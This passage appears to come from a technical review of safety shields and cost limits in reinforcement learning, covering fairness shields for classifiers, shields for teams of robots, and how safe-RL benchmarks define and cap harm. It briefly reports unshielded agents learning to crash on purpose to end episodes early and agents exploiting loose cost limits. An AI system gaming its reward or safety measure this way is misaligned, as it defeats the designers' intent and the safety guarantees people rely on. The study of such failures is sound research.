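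The two measures can conflict in real data too. On Adult, a dataset for predicting people's income, Cano and colleagues trained one classifier for accuracy alone and another to equalise acceptance rates between men and women. Equalising acceptance rates reduced the gap in those rates from 16.5 percentage points to 0.2, but widened the gap in equal opportunity from 9.6 points to 32.8. The measures don't always conflict. On German Credit, a dataset of loan decisions, the same training method nearly eliminated both gaps between age groups.

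### What the shields cost in accuracy

Cano and colleagues tested their shields on these two datasets, as well as COMPAS, which concerns reoffending, and Bank Marketing. The groups differed by gender, race or age. For each combination, they trained five classifiers, four of them with methods meant to reduce bias, and simulated 30 runs with and without a shield. The horizon was 100 people for demographic parity and 75 for equal opportunity, with limits between 0.05 and 0.2. Unshielded classifiers exceeded the limit in about 44 per cent of cases for demographic parity and 65 per cent for equal opportunity, while shielded classifiers never exceeded it.

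The loss of accuracy varied greatly. The table shows this loss for the classifiers trained without any fairness method, at a limit of 0.1. The last column shows the loss from rejecting everyone, calculated from each classifier's accuracy and the share of people in the data for whom rejection is the correct answer.

| Data and groups | Demographic parity shield | Equal opportunity shield | Rejecting everyone |
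|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 1.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| Bank Marketing, age | 8.7% | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| COMPAS, race | 1.0% | 18.9% | 15.9% |
| German Credit, gender | 0.5% | 54.4% | 60.3% |

The last two columns are very similar if the reported losses are percentages of the classifier's original accuracy. If they were percentage points, the shielded German Credit classifier would be right only 21 per cent of the time, less often than one that rejects everyone. The equal opportunity shield probably rejected nearly everyone in many runs. Rejecting everyone satisfies the measure perfectly, because the acceptance rate among qualified people is then zero in both groups.

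The guarantee itself pushes the shield towards such extremes. The remaining applicants might all be unqualified, and then none of them would count towards the measure, so the shield cannot rely on correcting a gap later and has to stay within the limit after every decision. If only one qualified person from a group has applied and the shield accepted them, that group's rate is 1, and the other group's rate must not fall below 0.9. Until enough qualified people from both groups have applied, the shield has to accept almost all of them or almost none.

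On German Credit, accepting everyone would have met the limit just as well and lowered accuracy by only about 7 per cent, because 70 per cent of the people in the data are good credit risks. The shield had no information that favoured this option, because Cano and colleagues computed it assuming that the classifier recommends acceptance and rejection equally often. The definition is under-specified as well as contestable, since it treats lending to everyone and lending to no one as equally fair.

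### Fairness that has to last

A company that keeps hiring needs to stay fair over time, but repeating a shield that ensures fairness within one period does not guarantee this. Suppose each period has 50 applicants. In the first, one person from group A and 49 from group B apply, and the company rejects them all. In the second, 49 from group A and one from group B apply, and it accepts them all. The groups' acceptance rates are equal within each period, but over both periods the company has accepted 98 per cent of group A and 2 per cent of group B.

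Cano and colleagues compare three shields for this setting, in runs of ten periods with 50 people each.

| Shield | Method | Runs within the limit, demographic parity | Runs within the limit, equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static-Fair | Repeats the same one-period shield | 95.7% | 100% |
| Static-BW | Keeps each group's acceptance rate inside a fixed band | 83.1% | 56.4% |
| Dynamic | Recalculates each period from the totals so far | 100% | 100% |

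The Static-BW shield often failed because it stops enforcing the band when a period has too few people from one group. With a band 0.1 wide, it needs at least ten people from each group. In Bank Marketing, one age group makes up 2.6 per cent of the data, so a typical period has only one or two of its members, and the shield does not protect them.

*Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) describes a later design that intervenes more gradually. The shield overturns decisions at random, with a probability that rises as past decisions become more lopsided. In one version, two companies should each get half of a website's advertising slots. If one company has had 60 per cent of the slots, the shield overturns 4 per cent of further decisions in that company's favour. If it has had 80 per cent, the shield overturns 36 per cent.

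An experiment compared this energy shield with two of the earlier shields, Static-Fair and Dynamic, on the Adult, COMPAS and German Credit datasets, using demographic parity. All three had to keep the gap between groups below 0.15, and the energy shield also aimed for 0.075 in the long run. Over 500 decisions, the energy shield changed about 25 and ended with an average gap of 0.026. Static-Fair changed about 24 and ended at 0.036, while Dynamic changed only 6 and ended at 0.072. Dynamic met the 0.15 limit with far fewer changes, so the energy shield is better only if the smaller gap is worth changing about 19 more decisions.

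Designers of energy shields must also set a "burn-in", an initial period in which the limit does not apply. Some delay is unavoidable because acceptance rates are coarse when there are few applicants. After four applicants, for example, a rate can only be a multiple of 0.25. *Energy Shields for Fairness* acknowledges that choosing the length is also a value judgement and mentions a college that might wait two years before evaluating its shield. Applicants in those two years have no assurance that the college's treatment of their group will stay within the limit.

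### The case for writing the rule down

Any system that accepts some people and rejects others treats groups in a particular way, even if nobody planned it. The best argument for a fairness shield is that it puts this choice in writing. A rejected applicant, a court or a regulator can read that the rule allows a gap of 0.1 between the acceptance rates of men and women, and can argue for a different rule. Cano and colleagues also keep the shield separate from the classifier, as a trusted third party, so an auditor can compare each of the classifier's recommendations with the final decision and count the changes for each group.

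Bias corrections made during training are harder to examine. Each method in the experiments has its own numerical settings for trading accuracy against fairness. Cano and colleagues warn that these settings mean different things and that comparing them "is not informative". Few applicants would understand a setting of 1 in one method or 100 in another well enough to object to it.

This defence is convincing about the wording of the rule, but readers can't work out all of the rule's effects from its wording. They couldn't tell from "equal opportunity, gap at most 0.1" that a lender might turn away nearly everyone. The rule also covers only the groups it names. A shield that balances men and women could impose all five of its extra rejections on one ethnic minority and still satisfy the rule. *Energy Shields for Fairness* leaves fairness between more than two groups to future work. The operator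 would have to publish both the rule and the results for other groups.

### Unequal burdens in teams of agents

No published study appears to have measured group bias caused by shields in multi-agent reinforcement learning. Such bias is possible, because a rule that prevents every collision can still make the same robots give way each time. Some safety filters for several agents explicitly set how much each agent gives way. *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (2026) describes weights that determine how far each agent must depart from its preferred action to keep everyone safe.

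The closest measurements concern cost limits. Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bears the Burden?*, observe that existing methods enforce a shared limit but "none asks which agents should absorb it". Their method learns to divide the penalty for a shared cost among the agents to maximise their total reward. In one test, three buildings had to keep their combined electricity demand under a cap. Equal penalties left two buildings too cold and one too warm. The learned division put about 39 per cent of the penalty on each cold building and 22 per cent on the warm one. Across three training runs, the total discomfort penalty fell by about 14 per cent on average, while demand above the cap hardly changed.

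The cold buildings benefited from using less cooling, so equal shares were not the fairest arrangement here. But a method that maximises the total would also make one agent worse off whenever the others together gained more than it lost. Cao and colleagues do not test whether the burden falls on a particular group.

*Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, by La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues, adapts demographic parity to agents by comparing the expected rewards of two groups that differ only in a sensitive attribute. The method penalizes the difference during training and does not use a shield. Measuring this difference in the same team of agents with and without a shield would show how much of the inequality the shield causes.

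## Shields for teams of agents

Actions that are safe individually can be dangerous in combination, so a team's safety specification has to cover joint actions. A designer who wants to give each agent its own rule must therefore decide which agents give way to which others.

### Two robots at a doorway

Two warehouse robots stand on opposite sides of a doorway with room for only one. Each can enter or wait, and they collide only if both enter.

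A central shield that monitors both robots' choices can permit all three safe joint actions and step in only when both robots try to enter. Suppose instead that each robot has its own list of permitted actions and can't find out what the other has chosen. If both lists include entering, the robots may collide, so at least one list must leave it out. In general, if robot 1 may choose any action in a set U₁ and robot 2 any action in a set U₂, every pair of actions from the two sets must be safe.

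| Rule | Robot 1 may | Robot 2 may | Joint actions permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central shield | Enter or wait | Enter or wait, but not both enter | 3 |
| Right of way for robot 1 | Enter or wait | Wait | 2 |
| Each robot safe whatever the other does | Wait | Wait | 1 |

Under the strictest rule, neither robot ever gets through the door. Giving robot 1 the right of way is better, but robot 2 must then wait even when robot 1 has no reason to enter. If robot 1 has stopped by the door to recharge, robot 2 could be stuck for hours, even though a central shield would let it through.

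The robots can still take turns without a central shield if their rules depend on something they both know. With synchronised clocks, for example, robot 1 could enter only in even minutes and robot 2 only in odd ones. Separate permissions based only on the robots' positions are more restrictive, because the robots can't tell from their positions alone whose turn it is.

### One shield for the team, or one for each area

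*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) gave the first safety guarantees for several agents learning together. The researchers first tested whether penalties alone would keep the agents safe. Two agents had to cross each of four grid maps. They earned 100 points for reaching their targets and lost 1 for each move, 10 for hitting a wall and normally 30 for hitting each other. The researchers then varied the penalty for hitting each other.

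Some of the agents used independent Q-learning, in which each agent estimates the value of its own actions and ignores the others. Raising the penalty for collisions did not reliably eliminate them, and it made these agents take longer to reach their targets. On two maps, they avoided the risk by not going to their targets at all. Agents using CQ-learning, which takes the other agent into account only where conflicts arise, did much better. Their collisions fell quickly at a fairly low penalty, but not to zero.

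A centralised shield eliminated collisions. When it replaces an unsafe joint action, it changes as few agents' actions as possible. The table shows results after 1,000 training episodes, averaged over ten runs. The collision counts appear to be totals for ten test episodes, since the rewards are consistent only with that reading.

| Map | Collisions, independent Q-learning | Collisions, CQ-learning | Collisions, CQ-learning with either shield | Steps: no shield, centralised, factored (all CQ-learning) |
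|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 20.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 8.7, 7.0, 7.3 |
| Pentagon | 11.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 11.0, 12.1, 13.2 |
| MIT | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 42.9, 28.4, 30.0 |
| SUNY | 72.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 14.0, 12.0, 14.0 |

On three of the four maps, the centralised shield also shortened the agents' routes. But the computation needed to build such a shield grows exponentially with the number of agents, and ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not build one for more than two agents on these maps.

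The alternative was a set of *factored shields*, each covering a three-by-three block of squares and whichever agents are in it. An agent can cross into another block only if both blocks' shields allow it, and otherwise stays where it is. This can cause delays, which may be why agents with factored shields took slightly longer than those with a centralised shield on every map.

Factored shields made it possible to protect four agents moving around an open space. Over 20,000 training episodes, unshielded agents collided about 207 times in one layout and 14,419 times in another, while shielded agents never collided. The larger figure is weak evidence of what penalties can achieve, because the penalty for a collision was only 1 point. In that layout, the unshielded agents earned more than the shielded ones.

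ElSayed-Aly and colleagues drew the borders between the blocks by hand, using what they knew about each problem. These borders help only if the agents spread out. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) point out in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* that factored shields save little computation when many agents interact in the same area.

Even a centralised shield needs a rule for which agent gives way. If both robots try to enter the doorway, stopping either one changes a single action, so the principle of changing as few actions as possible doesn't determine which to stop. If the designer always breaks the tie in favour of robot 1, robot 2 has to wait every time. The shield also penalises each agent whose action it changes, so robot 2 would probably learn to stop trying to enter.

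### Splitting a central shield

With a centralised or factored shield, agents must report what they intend to do before they act, which requires fast and reliable communication. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) splits a central shield into one shield per agent. These *decentralised shields* need no communication once the agents start work.

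Any combination of actions that the separate shields individually permit must be safe, as at the doorway. Each shield must also be able to track its own state without information about the other agents' actions. This can be difficult if a shield depends on past actions. For example, if several agents each control a water valve, an agent that sees no water coming from another's valve may be unable to tell whether that valve is closed or is open with no flow at that moment.

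The splitting procedure handles one situation at a time. It picks any joint action that the central shield permits, then tries to add actions for each agent in turn. It keeps an addition only if every new combination is safe and lets all agents work out the shield's next state. At the doorway, it might begin with both robots waiting. It can then let robot 1 enter, because robot 2 is certain to wait. It can't let robot 2 enter as well, because one of the new combinations would be a collision.

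Robot 1 gets the right of way only because it comes first in the procedure's order. Melcer and colleagues note that the starting action and the order of the agents are arbitrary, and suggest shuffling the order as an optional refinement. Neither choice affects safety, but both can affect how well the team performs and which agent has to wait.

In tests on the same four maps, the central shield forbade an average of 1.70 of the 25 possible joint actions, while the split shields forbade 2.93. The extra restrictions apply when the agents are close together, which is when coordination matters most.

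Agents with central or split shields had no collisions. Melcer and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of shield perform comparably, although agents with split shields earned less in six of the eight map tests. The largest gap was on the Pentagon map with random starting positions, where agents with split shields averaged 80.3 points and those with a central shield averaged 88.4. Agents with split shields did better in a different test, in which two particles had momentum but the agents could observe only their relative positions. From a fixed start, they earned 82.8 points, compared with 70.9 for agents with a central shield.

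This procedure always produces a safe set of shields if a central shield exists and all the agents can observe the information it uses. At worst, the shields allow only one joint action in each situation, which leaves the agents no choice. The procedure is guaranteed to produce the most permissive set possible only if the central shield already has both required properties, and the doorway shield doesn't have both.

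Building separate shields directly from a specification is harder still. Melcer and colleagues warn that this problem "may even be undecidable in some cases", meaning that no algorithm could solve every instance. They base this on similar problems, known to be undecidable, in which several controllers have to act without communicating.

Requiring shared observations is a serious restriction because a robot often cannot see what its teammate sees. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024), in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*, extend the approach to agents that observe different things. Their later work describes this method as "best-effort" because it searches for suitable shields but may not find them.

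### Taking turns without seeing each other

Memory can make up for some of the missing information. Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, give an example with two agents that see nothing and must reach their targets without colliding. No shield based only on current observations can help them, because their observations never change. Instead, the designer writes a sequence of safe positions for the pair, and each agent's shield follows it from a known starting point. An automatic check showed that neither a collision nor a shield failure was possible.

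For less predictable situations, Yang and Yoshida compared two ways of writing the rule. A conservative shield is designed to keep the agents in safe positions and often makes them stand still. A permissive shield distinguishes between the situations that are possible given the agents' observations, so it can approve more moves. Both shields eliminated collisions, but they differed greatly in how often all the agents reached their targets. The table shows results for a 4-by-4 grid with nine obstacles, where the agents chose randomly among the permitted moves.

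| Agents and range of vision | All reached targets, conservative shield | All reached targets, permissive shield | Permissive shield had no safe action to offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, 2 squares | 5.1% | 92.9% | 0% |
| Two agents, no vision | 4.6% | 29.5% | 32.5% |
| Three agents, 2 squares | 0.9% | 53.3% | 2.2% |
| Three agents, 1 square | 0.6% | 25.6% | 41.4% |

Without a shield, pairs of agents collided in 73 per cent of runs and groups of three in 97 per cent. The conservative shield prevented all these collisions, but agents using it were less likely to reach their targets than unshielded agents moving at random. The two shields would get the same score on a safety measure based on collisions.

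The permissive shield has a different weakness in that it sometimes cannot guarantee that any action is safe. This happened in 41 per cent of runs with three agents that could see only one square around them, and these runs counted as shield failures. A designer of real robots would have to choose a fallback action for such cases without any guarantee that it was safe.

### Breaking a team rule into individual duties

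Shields can allow each agent more freedom if the other agents are guaranteed to behave in a certain way. Brorholt and colleagues use this idea to build *compositional shields*, which engineers can compute separately and then combine to protect the whole team. Their main example is a line of cars in which each controlled car chooses every second whether to brake, coast or accelerate. The gap between neighbouring cars must stay above 0 and below 200 metres.

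For most of the cars, no shield can guarantee the gap to the car ahead, so the obvious approach of making each car responsible for that gap doesn't work. A car can't stop the one behind from running into it, and in the model a crash brings both cars to a standstill. The car that was hit can then no longer control its distance from the car ahead.

The solution is to let each car assume that the cars behind it will do their duty. Numbering the cars from the back, with Gᵢ standing for the duty of car i, the argument is:

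car 1 guarantees G₁ without any assumptions

car 2 guarantees G₂, assuming G₁

car 3 guarantees G₃, assuming G₁ and G₂, and so on.

If every step holds and each shield always leaves its car at least one permitted action, all the duties hold at once. The designer must choose duties that together are at least as strict as the original team rule. The fixed order prevents circular reasoning, such as each robot at the doorway entering because it assumes the other will wait.

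Computing a separate shield for each car takes far less time than computing one central shield. Brorholt and colleagues tried to compute a central shield for three cars with a maximum gap of 200 metres, but stopped after 12 hours, when it was less than 3 per cent complete. When they reduced the maximum gap to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. At 200 metres, a single car's shield took 6.5 seconds, and they reused it for every controlled car in a line of ten.

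The loss in performance from shielding is hard to measure. The cars' score was the total of their following distances, so lower was better. Shielded cars that learned one after another scored 26,435. The best unshielded cars, which learned together using a multi-agent version of PPO, scored 16,854, but they drove so close that they risked crashing. Some of this gap is unavoidable because driving safely requires longer following distances. The separate shields may also forbid some safe manoeuvres, but measuring how much this adds would require a central shield for ten cars, which is far too large to compute.

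Individual duties can also forbid things that the original rule allowed. In a second test, ten chemical production units passed material to each other and to two groups of consumers. No unit was allowed to overflow, and the two that supplied the consumers were not allowed to run empty. One of these two could not guarantee that it would never run empty unless the units feeding it also kept some stock. Brorholt and colleagues therefore gave all ten units the duty never to run empty, although the original rule let eight of them run empty.

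Shielded units still did well under the stricter duties. Those that learned one at a time reached a cost of 172, compared with 291 for the best unshielded ones. But the researchers chose the duties themselves. They call finding them "an art" and leave automating it to future work. Another designer might have chosen different duties and produced a team that behaves differently under the same overall rule.

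### Contracts that the agents certify together

A fixed order of duties is awkward when agents depend on each other, as two robots sharing an aisle might. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) allows this mutual dependence through a *contract*, a set of promises, one from each agent, that together imply the team's safety rule. Each agent's shield can rely on the other agents to keep their promises.

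To avoid circular reasoning, an algorithm checks the whole contract at once. It starts with every possible combination of the environment's state and the status of the promises, and discards those in which an agent has broken its promise. It then discards any combination where no set of separate permissions for the agents can guarantee that they stay within the remaining combinations. It repeats this step until it can discard no more. If the starting combination remains, the contract is safe to use.

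Adalat and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example equivalent to the doorway. If each agent's action must be safe whatever the other does, both must wait, even when the team would benefit most from letting agent 1 enter. If agent 2 is guaranteed to wait, agent 1 can enter safely.

That contract permits the same two joint actions as giving agent 1 the right of way. At any moment, a contract still consists of separate permissions, so it can't restore all the freedom of a central shield. Its advantage is that the system uses team reward to choose between possible arrangements, whereas the splitting procedure chooses arbitrarily. Before training, the algorithm builds a library of certified contracts. During training, the system tries them out, favours those with the highest recent team reward, and changes contract only between episodes. If the team earns 5 when robot 1 goes first and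 1 when robot 2 does, the system should learn to let robot 1 go first.

Adalat and colleagues prove that the team stays safe whichever certified contracts it uses. They also prove that the team can achieve the best safe performance if a contract in the library permits it, but they do not prove that training will find that contract.

Ordinary separate shields can prevent agents from finishing a task, as the Pressure Plate test shows. Two agents, the holders, stand on plates to keep two doors open while a third, the runner, passes through to a goal. The safety rule requires the runner to have a way back until it reaches the goal. The runner could be trapped if the holders stepped off their plates, so its shield keeps it away from the doors entirely. A contract that commits the holders to staying on their plates lets the runner go through.

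In two other tests, ordinary shields could not enforce the rule at all. One rule prohibited a warehouse robot from blocking another that was carrying a requested shelf. The other required agents to keep each other's reserved routes clear, but an agent cannot force a teammate standing on its route to move. Contracts worked in both cases. In the remaining three environments, where ordinary shields could be used, contracts led to higher rewards, which approached those of agents under central control.

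The ordinary shields in these comparisons are stricter than necessary, because they require each agent to be safe whatever its teammates do. The splitting procedure of Melcer and colleagues is less strict, since it lets each agent rely on the others' shields. It would have made a fairer comparison, but it does not appear to be among the fifteen methods that Adalat and colleagues tested. The experiments also used only two or three learning agents, with three training runs per setting, so they do not show how well the search for contracts works for large teams.

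People still have to define the terms in which the algorithm can express a promise. The holders' promise was possible because the researchers had defined what it means to abandon a plate. The search covered only two contracts in that test and certified one, while in the car-following test it covered 12,001 and certified 22. Adalat and colleagues also chose to select contracts by total team reward, which can leave the same agent giving way every time if that benefits the team.

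### Learning the constraint instead

Another option is to let the agents learn which actions are safe. In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Melcer, Amato and Tripakis train a shield for each agent alongside its policy, without a formal specification or a model of the environment. But the agents receive a signal whenever they commit a safety violation, so somebody still has to decide what counts as a violation.

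Each agent's shield is a neural network that scores its possible actions from 0 to 1 and permits those above 0.5. The system combines these scores to predict whether a joint action is safe:

F(s, a) = max( D(s, a), min Fᵢ(s, aᵢ) )

Fᵢ is the score that agent i's shield gives to that agent's action, and the minimum is taken over all agents. D is an additional network that takes the whole joint action as input. If every shield approves its agent's action, F must also be above 0.5. When such a joint action causes a collision, the prediction was wrong, and training can correct it only by lowering at least one agent's score.

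At the doorway, the shields might at first let both robots enter. After enough collisions, training would lower one robot's score for entering until its shield forbade the action. The network D can record that this robot could enter safely while the other waits, but D isn't used to decide which actions are permitted. A learned shield therefore also gives one robot the right of way, and the course of training determines which one.

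Melcer and colleagues tested their shields on a grid map and in a version of the video game Overcooked, where two cooks share a cramped kitchen. The number of unsafe actions per episode fell to zero during training. On the grid, unshielded agents at first learned to crash on purpose, because a collision ended the episode and they lost points at every step. The learned shields soon blocked this strategy. In the kitchen, unshielded agents with a large collision penalty learned nothing useful, while agents with learned shields earned almost as much reward as unshielded agents without the large penalty.

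Unlike hand-written shields, learned shields must be trained on violations before they can prevent them, so they give no protection early in training. Even after training, they guarantee safety only if the networks have correctly learned which joint actions are dangerous, and the experiments can't establish this for situations the agents never encountered. The method also assumes that all agents can see everything and that every state offers a safe action, but a vehicle already moving too fast to stop may have no safe action.

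Amir, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCoDe*, combine the two approaches. They keep a hand-written controller with its collision constraints and let each agent learn one further constraint:

‖u − a‖ ≤ b

Here u is the movement the controller chooses, a is the movement a neural network suggests, and b is the greatest distance allowed between u and a. The robot follows the network closely when b is small and mostly follows the original controller when b is large. The network receives messages from nearby robots, so this method depends on communication, unlike decentralised shields.

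The researchers tested the learned constraint with six real robots in a corridor 90 centimetres wide and 6.4 metres long. Two teams started at opposite ends and had to swap places. With only the hand-written controller, the robots got stuck in every run, typically when the teams met near the middle. With the learned constraint added, they consistently got past each other and kept to their safety margins.

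Robots that stand still don't collide, so they satisfied the hand-written rule. Its definition of safety did not require them to get anywhere. Designers can sometimes add such a requirement. Adalat and colleagues, for example, defined a deadlock between trains as a safety violation in one of their tests. Deadlock is easier to define on a single railway track than in an open space, where it may be hard to specify in advance every way robots can block each other.

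In simulation, the combined method also earned more than the hand-written controller alone in all four tasks that Amir and colleagues tried.

| Task | Hand-written controller | Learned policy with a safety shield | ReCoDe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping places in a corridor | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Passing obstacles while staying in contact | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Reaching goals in a crowded room | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
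| Positioning sensors | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The figures are each method's average reward per time step over its best six consecutive training steps. Agents that learned without constraints did far worse, with negative rewards in every task.

Amir and colleagues believe the method works because robots follow the network closely in crowds and rely more on the original controller when the way is clear. The measurements support this only weakly. The correlation between b and the number of nearby robots was about −0.03, so crowding accounted for roughly a thousandth of the variation in b.

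ReCoDe keeps the guarantee against collisions that a fully learned shield gives up, because its learned constraint can only narrow the choices that the hand-written ones allow. It does not guarantee that the robots will avoid getting stuck. The evidence that they avoid it comes from the simulations and the corridor trials, and a different building or a larger team could produce deadlocks that the network has never learned to resolve.

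## Cost functions and written instructions as definitions of safety

Researchers who cap an agent's total cost, instead of overriding its actions, often take the cost function from a benchmark, a shared set of simulated tasks whose designers decide what counts as harm. When researchers later call a method safe on that benchmark, they mean that it kept the total cost low under that definition of harm.

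### What the benchmarks count as harm

*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (2021) introduced the benchmark Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, named after its physics simulator, because safe multi-agent learning had no public benchmark. Each agent controls some of the joints of one simulated body, such as a four-legged "ant", and together they try to run down a corridor. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Robot Control* gives the exact cost functions and adds Safe Multi-Agent Isaac Gym, where one robotic hand passes an object to another. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer benchmark with eight single-agent tasks.

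| Task | What incurs a cost | What the cost leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo, Ant | Being within 1.8 metres of a wall, or toppling over | How hard the ant hits the wall |
| MuJoCo, HalfCheetah | Being within 9 metres of a moving bomb | Running into the corridor walls |
| Isaac Gym, hand-over | Moving one finger of the first hand outside its permitted range | The other fingers, and dropping the object |
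| CRAX, Goal and Push | Touching a solid hazard or entering an open one | In Push, anything that happens to the block |
| CRAX, Circle | Leaving the permitted area or entering a hazard | How far outside the area the agent goes |
| CRAX, Velocity | Exceeding a speed limit | By how much |
| CRAX, Height | Raising the centre of mass above a set height | Where the head is |
| CRAX, Lift | Touching the floor with a restricted foot | How hard the foot lands |
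| CRAX, Pathway | Stepping into a hazard zone, or falling | Contact between a zone and other parts of the body |
| CRAX, Reach | Moving a robot arm over a hazard | Overlaps between the points checked along the arm |

Many of these costs are all or nothing. An ant that walks upright 1.7 metres from the wall incurs the same cost of 1 as an ant that lies on its side against it. The two MuJoCo tasks also treat walls differently, since the cheetah incurs no cost for hitting them. CRAX's Height task is meant to simulate a low ceiling, but a humanoid could hold its head above that ceiling without incurring a cost if it kept its centre of mass low enough.

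A simple cost suits the benchmarks' purpose, which is to compare learning algorithms, because it makes the comparison easy to repeat. For that purpose, 1.8 metres doesn't have to be the right distance for a real machine. But a factory owner would still have to find out whether the cost measures the harm that matters in the factory.

### Who sets the limit

In Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, the researchers running an experiment choose the cost limit. A demonstration on the benchmark's page uses 10 for one of the ant tasks. *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues, 2024) uses 5 for the ant and 20 for the cheetah. An ant with an average cost of 8 would fail with a limit of 5 but pass with a limit of 10.

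Tomilin and colleagues set a default cost limit of 25 for all eight CRAX tasks, although a cost of 25 corresponds to different behavior in each. If every violating step adds 1 to the cost, the humanoid can break the speed limit for about 0.4 seconds per episode, because its controller acts every 0.015 seconds. The six-legged robot in Lift acts every 0.05 seconds, so it can keep a foot that isn't allowed to touch the floor there for 1.25 seconds.

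Each robot's speed limit is based on the speed that an unconstrained robot of the same type reaches. At the easiest level, the limit equals that speed, which is 1.41 metres per second for the humanoid and 2.62 for the ant. At the hardest level, it is half that. This keeps the difficulty similar across robots, but it does not account for the speed at which a robot would injure a bystander.

A limit can also be too loose to have any effect. On two of the eight tasks at the easiest level, agents trained with ordinary PPO, which ignores costs, stayed below the limit of 25, so meeting the limit on those tasks is not evidence that a safety method works. A different unconstrained algorithm exceeded the limit on one of the two tasks, so a limit that has no effect on one learner may still restrict another.

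Agents tend to use up whatever harm the limit allows. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026), agents on two ant tasks had an average cost of zero after 100,000 steps of training. The cost then rose as they learned to get more reward by taking more risk, and on one task it exceeded the limit for a while before falling back. This is expected when a method penalises only costs above the limit, so a designer who sets the limit at 25 but hopes for 5 should set it at 5. But stricter limits can greatly reduce reward. When Tomilin and colleagues tested one such method with limits of 15, 25 and 35, lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced the agents' reward much more than raising it to 35 increased it.

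### What an average permits

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object to limits on average cost because such limits treat rare severe events like frequent mild ones. Suppose the limit is an average cost of 10 per episode. Policy A incurs a cost of 10 in every episode, while policy B incurs none in 99 episodes and 1,000 in the hundredth. Both policies meet the limit, even if A's costs represent scratches and B's represents a wrecked machine.

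Other kinds of limit can separate the two policies:

| Rule | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of at most 10 | Passes, at 10 | Passes, at 10 |
| Cost above 10 in at most 5% of episodes | Passes, at 0% | Passes, at 1% |
| Average of at most 50 over the worst 5% of episodes | Passes, at 10 | Fails, at 200 |
| No cost at any step | Fails | Fails |

The third rule limits the *conditional value at risk*, the average cost over the worst episodes. The designer chooses what share of episodes to count, and that choice can determine whether a policy passes. One algorithm that Eckel and colleagues tested uses the worst half. Policy B averages a cost of 20 over its worst half, so it would pass the same limit of 50.

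Checking a policy against a limit on its worst cases also requires enough test episodes for those cases to occur. Tomilin and colleagues evaluate each trained policy over 128 episodes. If policy B's disasters occur at random, about 28 per cent of such evaluations would contain none, and B would appear perfectly safe.

Eckel and colleagues propose another measure for use during training, the longest unbroken run of costly steps as a share of the episode. In their example, two agents explore the edge of a forbidden area and accumulate similar total costs, but one spends eight steps in a row inside the area and the other at most three. The second agent scores better on their measure and also learns more about where the boundary is. However, the measure ignores how severe a violation is, so a fatal collision that takes one step would score better than a slow drift over a painted line.

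In theory, setting the limit on average cost to zero rules out all harm, because costs are never negative and so can average zero only if harm has no chance of occurring. But Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) point out in *E2CFD* that algorithms designed for an average limit still cause violations when the limit is zero. Many of these algorithms increase the penalty for harm only after harm has occurred.

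Even when a method is proven to keep costs within their limits, the working program may not. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* proves that an idealised version of its method, MACPO, keeps every agent's expected cost within its limit after each update. The version that trains neural networks has to approximate several steps. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) notes that, because of these approximations and sampling error, practical updates do not guarantee compliance in every run. The original paper reported zero costs on all the MuJoCo tasks. When *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* tested MACPO on three tasks, its average costs after ten million steps were between about 10 and 24, and it met the limit on only one.

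Limiting the average is reasonable for harm that builds up gradually, such as wear on a motor, but irreversible harm requires a rule that applies at every step.

### A limit for each agent or for the team

With several agents, the designer also has to decide whose costs to add up. In *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, each agent has its own cost functions and limits, and its cost at each step depends only on the current state and its own action. The paper defends this with the example of a car that runs a red light. The car may not immediately endanger any pedestrians, but the disrupted traffic can later create hazards for other cars, which would then incur their own costs.

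Aydeniz and colleagues argue that safety in a cooperating team is "inherently a team-level concept", since one collision can make the whole team fail. They replace the individual limits with a joint one:

individual: E[ Σ γᵗ cᵢ(sₜ, aᵢₜ) ] ≤ lᵢ for each agent i

team: E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, a₁ₜ, …, aₙₜ) ] ≤ l

Here cᵢ is the cost to agent i, lᵢ is that agent's limit, c is the cost of the joint action and l is the team's limit. To keep the comparison fair, each agent's limit was an equal share of the team's limit.

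Suppose two robots can have either a team limit of 20 on their combined cost or individual limits of 10 each. One works in a crowded aisle and has a cost of 15, while the other works in an empty aisle and has a cost of 2. Their total of 17 is within the team limit, but under individual limits the first robot fails and the second uses only 2 of its 10. Individual limits are therefore stricter, but they also better protect the people who work next to each robot. Under the team limit, one robot could cause all 20 units of harm, and the people next to it would bear the whole risk.

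Aydeniz and colleagues tested individual and team limits on simulated rovers that had to gather at points of interest in groups of three or four without colliding. They also rewarded the rovers for reaching unfamiliar situations, since constrained agents explore too little. With either limit, the rovers earned about as much reward as unconstrained ones and incurred half the cost. As the number of rovers grew, those with a team limit earned more than those with individual limits. In three games against an opponent, the team limit led to faster learning in one and made no significant difference in the other two.

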